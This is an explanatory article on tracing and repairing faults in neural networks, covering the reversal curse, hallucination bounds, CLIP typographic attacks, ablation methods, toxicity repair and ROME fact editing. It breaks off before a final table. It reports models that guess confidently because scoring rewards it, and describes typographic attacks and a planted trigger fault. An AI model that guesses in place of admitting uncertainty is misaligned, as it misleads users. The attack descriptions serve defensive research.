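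*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case in which the design is clearly at fault. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s, predicts each word from the two words before it. If it has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only "out of" in both cases, so it gives "her mind" the same probability each time. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. More examples cannot help, because the correct answer depends on "She" or "He", which the model doesn't use when it predicts the next word.

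Most faults are harder to attribute to data or design, so researchers change one and keep the other fixed. If a model improves when only the data change, its design was capable of learning the skill. If it doesn't improve, the result is ambiguous, because the new data may have been too few or of the wrong kind. Changing only the design works the same way, and an improvement shows that the data already contained enough information. Sometimes either change can fix the same fault.

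### Adding the missing grammar

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, changed only the data. They trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on 100 million tokens of web text and tested it on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Of BLiMP's 67 types of construction, they chose the nine on which the model did worst, all with scores below 50%.

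The lowest score was 20.9%, so the model preferred the wrong sentence about four times in five. In this construction, "only" allows words such as "ever" if it is in the right place. "Only the guests Maria invited ever arrived" is grammatical, while "The guests only Maria invited ever arrived" is not. The wrong sentence has "only" closer to "ever", which may mislead the model.

For each construction, the researchers replaced 1% of the web text with documents that another language model had written to include it. These documents totaled a million tokens but contained only about 3,000 sentences of the intended type. The researchers also tried smaller amounts of the targeted text. As a control, they trained a model with 1% synthetic text that targeted no construction. The table shows four of the nine constructions.

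| Construction | Web text only | 1% untargeted text | 0.01% targeted text | 1% targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" permitting "ever" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 41.9% | 69.4% |
| "It's himself that Daniel blamed" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 72.3% | 78.9% |
| Questions about a noun inside a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 40.5% | 52.2% |
| "The women who met Tom hurt themselves" | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 46.0% |

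Eight of the nine scores rose with 1% targeted text, but none of the eight reached mastery. Four ended above 60%, two were barely above 50%, and two were still below 50%. Untargeted text lowered one score by almost 11 points, so chance could explain part of the smallest gains (11.8 and 13.4 points).

The evidence is strongest for sentences like "It's himself that Daniel blamed", where about 30 examples nearly doubled the score. Training the same network on 100 times as much ordinary web text left the score at 36.2%. Llama-3 70B, a far larger model trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scored only 49.6%. GPT-2 Small therefore lacked examples of this construction rather than text in general.

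In the ninth construction, the last row of the table, the model has to choose "themselves" over "himself", although "Tom" is the nearer noun. It scored below 50% at every dose. Renduchintala and Bhatia suspect that the construction is hard to learn because the right noun is far away and the wrong one is distracting, and that it may need many more examples. They did not try doses above 1% or a different architecture, so the obstacle could be either the data or the design.

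The eight successes do not rule out that a better design could also fix these failures. SmolLM2, a family of small open models, scored 33.7% on the "himself" sentences with 135 million weights and 53.6% with 1.7 billion. The study lists the same web corpus for both sizes, though the larger model may have been trained on more of it.

Targeted data injection also passed a basic test for side effects. Overall BLiMP scores generally stayed the same or rose slightly, although the models did worse on some constructions that the researchers had not targeted.

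### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also see a fact many times and still fail to use it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that a model trained on "A is B" could not answer questions that required "B is A". They invented celebrities, so they knew exactly what the model had read about them, and wrote training sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for some celebrities, and the description always came first for others. Each group had 30 facts, each in 30 wordings. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these sentences and then asked it about the facts in new wordings.

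| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps the order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description that had appeared only after the name in training, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it hadn't learned the reversed fact even weakly. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that also trained on descriptions of other celebrities in both orders. But models could easily reverse the original sentence when it was in the prompt. The network can make the inference, so the problem lies in what it stores during training.

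A test on real people showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a parent of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it could name the child in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence than the test with invented names, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 may also have been trained to withhold information about private individuals, though Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

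The likely cause is that these models learn by predicting text from left to right. Leaving out the word "is", the loss on the sentence "A is B" is

$$L = -\log p(A) - \log p(B \mid A)$$

The second term trains the model to produce B after reading A, but neither term trains it to produce A after reading B. Berglund and colleagues sketch a possible explanation, in which a training step may add information about B to the network's representation of A without adding information about A to its representation of B. Grosse and colleagues' influence estimates are consistent with this. In those estimates, training passages with A before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than passages with the opposite order.

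Researchers have tested the explanation with two kinds of repair. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) changed the data. Its models trained on every text both forwards and backwards, with the words inside a name kept in order, so "Daphne Barrington is the director" also appeared as "director the is Daphne Barrington". The models still predicted the next token, but for a fact written as "A is B", B now came before A in half of the training text. With the same amount of computation, they did far better on reversal tasks than models trained only on forward text.

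*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) examined the training objective instead. GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. The two models also differ in other ways, so the better evidence is that BICO, a fine-tuning method with a different objective, raised Llama's score by about 70 points. A change to either the data or the objective can therefore remove much of the fault, which comes from combining data that states facts in only one order with an objective that trains the model only on that order.

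All these results come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show how well GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4 would do. Current models may seem able to reverse facts because their training data contain the best-known ones in both orders. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is now a well-known example, so a correct answer about him would be little evidence of that ability. A fair test would use newly invented facts and prevent the model from looking them up, since a model can reverse a sentence that is in its context.

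### Letters inside tokens

The word DEEPSEEK contains one D. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to count the Ds, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes, with answers as high as 7.

A tokenizer may split DEEPSEEK into the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The network receives each token as an entry from a fixed vocabulary, and the entry doesn't list the token's letters. To count the Es, the model must already have learned that EEP and SEE contain two each. It can learn this only indirectly, for instance from training texts that spell words out.

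However, hidden letters explain only part of this mistake, because the single D is a token of its own. The model needs to know only that the other three tokens contain no D. Kalai and colleagues also consider whether the question was too unlike the training data, but think a poor fit between the model and the task is more important.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably. Before answering, it writes out the word one letter at a time and checks each letter. R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model and a tokenizer but differ in their later training. R1's success is the main evidence that the tokenizer makes counting harder but not impossible.

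The comparison does not measure how much of V3's error came from the tokenizer, because R1's reasoning both separates the letters into their own tokens and counts them step by step. A controlled test could give V3 the word as D-E-E-P-S-E-E-K and ask for an immediate answer. A correct count would mean the original tokens were the main obstacle, while an incorrect one would mean the problem was counting. A more thorough test would train two networks on the same text, giving one ordinary tokens and the other single letters. Kalai and colleagues report neither test, so the tokenizer remains a plausible partial cause.

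### Birthdays that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that states them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

Their argument treats writing a true statement as at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. A language model can take this test by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

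$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that it misjudges. $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements that it could make. $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the real frequencies for the statements it accepts (its miscalibration). If a model cannot tell real birthdays from invented ones, it misjudges about half the test statements, and nearly all the birthdays it states will be false.

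The number of unknown birthdays depends on the data. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthdays appear exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the chance that the next statement will be about someone whose birthday has not appeared is also estimated at 20%. If many people have appeared only once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The model has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing such a person's birthday correctly. Pretraining teaches it to give dates about as often as real text does, so it will usually guess.

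For facts of this kind, the bound is

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

with a probability of at least 99%. The singleton rate, $\text{sr}$, is the share of the $N$ training examples whose fact appears only once, and $|\mathcal E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, so a well-calibrated model is wrong at least 19% of the time. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone subtracts 90 points, and the bound gives no information.

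*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result that did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know". Neither version depends on the architecture, so the bound would still apply to a better network. Removing false statements from the training text would not help either, because the proof already assumes it has none. Repeating facts in the text does help, and models rarely make mistakes about often-repeated facts such as the capitals of countries.

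The bound applies to base models, before fine-tuning. A system that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no such errors, but is not calibrated in the sense that pretraining encourages. The proof also assumes that the facts are unrelated and that each has only one wording. It explains why base models should invent birthdays, but does not predict how often a finished chatbot will.

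### When scoring rewards a guess

Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only raise the score. Developers who choose between training methods by accuracy will therefore tend to keep the ones that produce more guessing.

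The remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, then a model with probability $p$ of being right should expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is above zero only when $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure should expect to lose 0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. Scored on accuracy alone, it should guess.

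*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all made fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers. A developer looking only at accuracy would therefore reject the method.

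This supports the claim about incentives, but the researchers did not train any model under a different scoring rule. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one with a reward for accuracy and the other with a penalty for errors, and compare how often each guesses. In its blog post about the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, and blames the incentives they create.

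Some current models still guess often. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and measures the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model.

These figures measure how often a model guessed when it did not answer correctly, not how often it was wrong overall. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other 40, it would give about 24 wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more of the test's questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. Its high rate means that it guesses more often than it declines when it lacks the answer.

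A model can rise in at least one prominent ranking by guessing less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the Google model's gain on the firm's overall index to fewer hallucinations.

### Tracing an attention head to its training text

Training text can cause a behaviour only by changing the network. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced individual attention heads back to the text that helped form them. They concentrated on induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

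The method adapts the influence function in two ways. It replaces the test loss with a measure of how well the head does its job, $f$, and it considers only the head's own weights, $\theta_h$:

$$\mathcal I(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

The researchers applied it to the stretch of training in which induction heads appear, in four small Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then repeated that stretch with the same settings and data order. When they cancelled the effect of the highest-ranked training samples, at most 10% of the total, the heads developed later or more weakly. When they repeated those samples, the heads developed sooner. Doing the same with random samples made little difference.

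The top-ranked samples were repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and strings of meaningless characters. Synthetic text built from the same patterns raised the heads' scores by about 10% to 16% by the end of the stretch. The models' ability to use earlier text in a long passage rose and fell with the heads' scores.

But the samples mainly affected the timing. All the models eventually reached similar scores, and induction heads kept developing even when the researchers cancelled the effect of a random 95% of the samples. Almost any large body of text seems to contain enough repetition to produce them. A developer could not prevent induction heads by filtering out the top-ranked samples.

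An attention head and a training text can therefore both cause the same behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) extends the approach to refusal in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. It fits a simple formula that predicts refusal from the model's internal features, then estimates how each of 200 SFT examples changes the formula.

Both methods work with estimates, and the one for attention heads leaves out indirect effects. Induction heads rely on heads in earlier layers that track the previous token. A training sample that strengthens those earlier heads also helps the induction head, but the sample's score does not include that contribution.

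## Misread images in CLIP: scoring components and switching them off

A developer who can't change a model's data or design can still look for the components that produce a mistake and switch them off. Several teams have tried this on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP converts each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and its training brings the lists for a matching image and caption close together. To classify a photograph, a user supplies possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's.

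Goh, Cammarata and colleagues showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that CLIP can label an image by the text in it rather than the object it shows. CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod when a handwritten note on it said "iPod", and The Decoder describes a dog mislabelled as a pizza in the same way. Researchers call such images typographic attacks. OpenAI attributed the weakness to neurons that respond to a concept in both literal and symbolic form. Training on captions probably encourages this, since captions often repeat words visible in the image.

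### Scoring components by random ablation

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, introduced a method called COAR (component attribution via regression). A component here can be an attention head, a row of a weight matrix or a filter, which is a small pattern detector in an image network. COAR sets the weights of a random 5% or 10% of the components to zero, runs the network on an image, and records the margin. This is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct answer. COAR repeats this 50,000 to 200,000 times with different random subsets, then uses linear regression to fit

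$$f(z, C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

where $f(z, C')$ is the margin on image $z$ with the components in $C'$ switched off, $b$ is a constant, and $w_i$ is the score of component $i$ for that image. A negative score means that the component favours the error.

In a small invented example, a network has three components. Component A responds to the shape of an apple. B and C both respond to the word on the note, and either alone is enough to make the network label the image "iPod".

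| Switched off | Margin with A on | Margin with A off |
|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | −2 | −5 |
| B only | −2 | −5 |
| C only | −2 | −5 |
| Both B and C | 4 | 1 |

Switching off B or C alone changes nothing, so a test of one component at a time would give both a score of zero. Regression on all eight results gives A a score of 3 and B and C scores of −3 each. The regression correctly predicts that switching off both B and C will raise the margin by 6. Because its formula assumes that effects are additive, it also wrongly predicts a rise of 3 from switching off just one of them.

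To choose an edit, Shah and colleagues compare each component's scores on a set of target images $T$, which show the error, with its scores on a set of ordinary reference images $R$:

$$\tau_i = \frac{\bar w_i(T) - \bar w_i(R)}{\sqrt{s_i^2(T)/|T| + s_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the component's average score on a set and $s_i^2$ is the variance of its scores. They then ablate the components with the most negative $\tau_i$. This favours components that matter more for the error than for other answers, but ablating them can still make other answers worse. If C scored 3 on ordinary images, perhaps because it helps to recognise road signs, its $\tau_i$ could be even more negative, and ablating it would worsen CLIP's answers on those images. The developer therefore has to check accuracy on ordinary images when deciding how many components to ablate.

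Shah and colleagues tested COAR's predictions by ablating new random subsets of filters. In a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, the average correlation between predicted and actual margins was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative, which ablates one filter at a time. In a smaller network, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.68 when they ablated 15% of the filters instead of the 10% used to fit the scores. The scores are therefore useful for choosing which components to try, but each edit still needs to be tested.

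### Edits made with COAR

The table shows accuracy on the images each edit targeted. The edit in the second row was meant to make the network worse at one class.

| Target | Components ablated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ballpoint pen, labelled as a keyboard | 3 of 22,720 | Wrong | Correct |
| Chain-link fences, a class to forget | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Worst-scoring group of bird photographs | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
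| Worst-scoring group of celebrity photographs | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Images with a planted blue square | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |
| Objects with misleading written labels (CLIP) | 300, or 0.4% | 54% | 86% |

Most of the edits had little effect on overall accuracy, though the celebrity edit lowered it by 5 percentage points. Shah and colleagues could also correct every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set, with a median drop in accuracy of no more than 0.2%. But each correction was a separate edit to the original network, so this doesn't show that all the corrections would work together in one network.

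The blue square is the clearest test of the diagnosis because the researchers introduced the fault themselves, by adding the square to half of the aeroplane images in the training set. Adding it to test images then reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. Ablating 25 filters recovered most of the lost accuracy, and lowered accuracy on images without the square by less than a percentage point. But the researchers needed pairs of images with and without the square to find those filters, so they had to know what the trigger was.

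The components in CLIP were chosen using only 15 pairs of images, one with text added by computer and one without. The edit also worked beyond that style of lettering, on photographs of real written labels, where it brought accuracy close to the 95% that CLIP achieved without any text.

### Attention heads that respond to text

More recent repairs of CLIP switch off whole attention heads. CLIP's image network is usually a transformer that divides the picture into patches. An extra class token gathers information from the patches and becomes the summary that CLIP compares with the labels. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recover the word written in the image from the class token after each layer. The word was hard to recover until about halfway through the network, but by the last layer the probes were right more than 99% of the time.

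To find the heads responsible, they ranked every head by how much of its attention to the image fell on patches with text. They worked down the list, ablating a head if this improved accuracy on images with misleading text, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. Across five CLIP models, this selected 8 to 29 heads, at most about 10% of the total. Accuracy on three collections of images with misleading notes rose by 9 to 31 points. As the researchers reduced the heads' attention to the image step by step, the influence of the written word also declined. This is better evidence of a causal role than a single comparison with the heads on and off.

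The same repair worked on a version of CLIP for skin cancer. On one set of images, misleading text reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and ablating the chosen heads raised it to 81.4%.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a repair that requires no knowledge of the network, in which a separate program found the text in each image and blurred it. On ImageNet photographs with added words, blurring beat ablation by 2 to 11 points in all five models, and it barely affected accuracy on ordinary photographs. But the program has to process every new image, whereas ablation adds no computation once the heads are switched off.

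In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a faster way to choose the heads. They measured how strongly patches with text contributed to random directions in each head's output, which took less than a minute per model. In one model, accuracy on images with misleading text was 66.5% after ablating the top 4 heads, 76.3% after ablating the top 15, and 75.9% after ablating the top 24. About 15 heads therefore accounted for most of the fault that ablation could remove.

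*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), published by the same team in November, selects heads by the images that activate them most. If those images look unrelated, text may be all they have in common. The table gives average accuracy across five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix is an earlier method that learns an extra token to put before the label.

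| Repair | Ordinary photographs | Misleading text (RTA-100 images) | Misleading sticky notes | Text added by an image editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| New selection, heads always off | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| New selection, heads off only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

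As a control, Liu and colleagues ablated 20 random sets of heads in each model, each the same size as the chosen set. On average, ablating the random sets lowered accuracy on the images with added text in three of the five models and raised it by at most 7.9 points in the other two. Ablating the chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. In the largest model, though, the best random set did almost as well, with a gain of 12.6 points.

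That model's score on ordinary photographs also dropped by 3.3 points when the chosen heads were always switched off. Switching off a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the drop to 0.4 points.

### Retraining the layers most sensitive to toxic text

Ablation can remove a component's contribution but can't make the component do anything new. One alternative is to train only the suspect part of the network. *IRepair* (Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues, 2025) did this to reduce toxic output from two GPT-2 models and GPT-Neo, all with between 0.8 and 1.6 billion weights.

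Before each training step, IRepair measures how sensitive each layer is to a batch of toxic text $x$:

$$S_\ell = \left\lVert \nabla_{\theta_\ell}\left(-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)\right\rVert_2$$

This is the size of the gradient for the weights $\theta_\ell$ of layer $\ell$. IRepair then trains only the layer with the largest value, using harmless continuations of the same prompts. It chooses the layer again at each step. One version adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on ordinary text.

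Imtiaz and colleagues compared IRepair with three ways of training the whole model. They scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic answers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better for both toxicity and perplexity. The figures are averages over the three models.

| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.6 | 17.1 |
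| Whole model, on harmless text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Whole model, on harmless text with the penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| Whole model, with DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with the penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |

IRepair reduced toxicity more and did less damage than the whole-model methods, but its learning rate was 4 to 50 times as high as theirs. The researchers tuned each rate separately, and argue that training one layer at a time makes a higher rate safe. The comparison therefore supports IRepair as a whole, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing the right layers.

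As a better test of the choice, training the least sensitive layer at each step instead left toxicity almost unchanged, at 41.1. Choosing the most sensitive layer once and training only it did no better on average, at 40.9. With the penalty, training a fixed layer worked well in the larger GPT-2 model, where one layer was clearly more sensitive than the rest, but had little effect in the other two models. Toxicity in those two apparently depends on several layers.

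Sensitivity is also weaker evidence of a cause than ablation. A large gradient means that a small change to a layer would have a large effect on the probability of toxic text, but the toxicity could still come from elsewhere in the model. The researchers tested only toxicity, on small models that are now several years old.

### Unfamiliar states and compensation

Shah and colleagues warn that ablating a component is not the same as removing it. The rest of the network was trained with the component in place, so setting its weights to zero may give later layers activations they never received in training. Accuracy may then fall because of this general disruption, not because the component's function was lost. The disruption can be large. Ablating Liu and colleagues' random sets lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the model.

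This is a bigger problem for explaining a network than for repairing it. If ablation corrects the misread images and leaves other answers unchanged, the repair works even if the network is in an unfamiliar state. General disruption is also unlikely to produce so many correct answers. COAR's scores still predicted the results well when Shah and colleagues weakened components slightly instead of switching them off.

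Other components may also compensate for the missing one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer partly compensated. A component can therefore look unimportant even though the intact network relies on it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these other components do not switch on in response to damage. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured the contribution of later components. If $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, with 1 as its normal value and 0 as no information, the contribution of component $r$ was close to a straight line:

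$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope. These 52 act as counterweights, which oppose the main neurons even in the intact model. Suppose a neuron adds 3 points to the correct verdict's score and a counterweight subtracts a third of whatever the neuron adds. Ablating the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2 points.

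A repair should be judged by the net change of 2, which a test of the edited model measures directly. Compensation is more of a problem when choosing what to ablate. COAR reduces it by ablating many components together, but any particular pair is rarely off at the same time. If COAR ablated 5% of components in the apple example, B and C would both be off in about one run in 400, and their scores would shrink from −3 to about −0.3. Dyslexify instead tests each new head with the earlier ones already off, but it would still skip both B and C, since switching off either one helps only if the other is already off.

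### Components with more than one use

The heads that make CLIP misread the apple also let it read useful text. After Dyslexify, accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8.6 to 30.5 points, with the largest drop in the smallest model, from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the edited models only where misleading text is a greater risk than missing useful text. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect in their November study, so the small loss in their table covers only object recognition.

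The heads respond to more than words. In the November study, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in the smallest model, and even a blank border produced a partly similar one. Some of the heads that seem to read text may therefore respond to borders in general. The researchers warn that the repair might not work on handwriting, heavily distorted letters or very faint text.

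Dyslexify changes only what the heads write to the class token, so the patches still contain the text. This is enough when CLIP classifies an image by itself, but many chatbots that accept images also use the patches. Liu and colleagues therefore ablated the heads' whole output in the image networks of three families of such models. In most of the Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL models, accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by only about one or two points. In one comparison, ablating random heads worked about as well on the easier questions. In InternVL3.5, ablation made almost no difference, and two runs of the selection method did not select the same heads in the deeper layers.

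## The Eiffel Tower in Rome: locating a fact and rewriting it

Correcting a wrong fact means replacing it with the right one, whereas switching off a component only removes what it contributes. Researchers often test ways of replacing facts by writing a false one into a language model, because the model is unlikely to contain it already. In the best-known example, from the project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, a small change to the weights of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, makes it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *But is it really in Rome?*, a forum post about the method's limits, quotes an edited model that places the tower "right across from St Peter's Basilica in Rome, Italy".

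Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the network that recalls a fact, then changed the weights there. Later researchers have questioned whether locating a fact helps with editing it.

### Causal tracing

The method for finding the fact, causal tracing, starts with a prompt that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers run the prompt in three ways:

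1. In the clean run, they record every hidden state, which is the list of numbers for one token after one layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, "Space Needle", before the first layer. The model will then usually give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run. They repeat this for every token and every layer.

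The indirect effect of a hidden state $h$ is the probability that restoring it brings back:

$$\text{IE}(h) = P_{\text{restored } h}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

where $o$ is the correct answer. Suppose that noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 90% to 5%, and restoring one hidden state raises it to 45%. The indirect effect of that state is 40 percentage points. Tracing therefore measures what is enough to recover an answer, while ablation measures what the answer depends on.

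Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. On average, noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring hidden states near the end of the network, at the last token of the prompt, had a large effect, as expected just before the model answers. More surprisingly, so did restoring states in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

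A hidden state combines the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks, so the researchers also restored each kind of output separately. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers then restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This is good evidence that the MLP blocks between those layers help recall the fact.

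Meng and colleagues proposed that each of these blocks receives a representation of the subject and adds what the model has learned about it. Attention heads in later layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store a given fact.

### ROME: a new value for one key

To test this account, the researchers introduced ROME (rank-one model editing). An MLP block ends with a weight matrix $W$, which turns a list of activations $k$ into the block's output, $v = Wk$. ROME treats $W$ as a store of keys and values, where the key $k$ identifies a subject and the value $v$ holds what the model knows about it. An edit has three steps:

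1. Find the subject's key, $k_*$. ROME averages the activations that enter $W$ at the last token of "Eiffel Tower", with 50 different short passages of random text before the name.
2. Find a new value, $v_*$. ROME searches for an output that would make the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a".
3. Change the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

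$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the new value and the old one. $C$ is the covariance of the layer's keys, which describes the directions in which they usually point. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. The change to $W$ is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, the same form as an adapter with $r = 1$.

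For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$(W' - W)\,k = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how much the other key overlaps with the edited one. If they overlap, editing one subject also changes the other.

Suppose that keys and values have only two numbers each, and that $C$ is the identity matrix, so $C^{-1}$ changes nothing. The first number of a value favours "Paris" and the second favours "Rome". The Eiffel Tower has the key $(1, 0)$ and the Louvre has the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. Before the edit, both retrieve the value $(1, 0)$, for Paris. To move the tower, set $v_* = (0, 1)$, so the difference is $(-1, 1)$:

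$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Eiffel Tower now retrieves $(0, 1)$, the value for Rome. The Louvre's value has moved by 0.6 of the edit to $(0.4, 0.6)$, which is enough to favour Rome as well. A subject with the key $(0, 1)$ still retrieves the same value as before, because its key has no overlap with the tower's.

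The covariance reduces this side effect for common keys. If keys like the Louvre's were so frequent that $C = I + 9kk^\top$, with $k = (0.6, 0.8)$, the output for the Louvre would change by only 0.09 of the edit. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so subjects have far more room for separate keys, but the keys of closely related subjects may still overlap.

### Reliability, generalisation and locality

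The first three tests of a model edit are reliability (the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit), generalisation (it also gives that answer to reworded prompts) and locality (its answers about other subjects stay the same).

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to measure these properties. It contains 21,919 false statements, with reworded prompts and prompts about similar subjects. CounterFact's efficacy and paraphrase scores each give the share of prompts for which the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the true one. The neighbourhood score gives the share of prompts about subjects with the same original answer for which the true answer is still more probable than the new one.

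The table shows the original results for single edits to GPT-2 XL. MEND is an earlier method that trains a second network to predict the change in weights.

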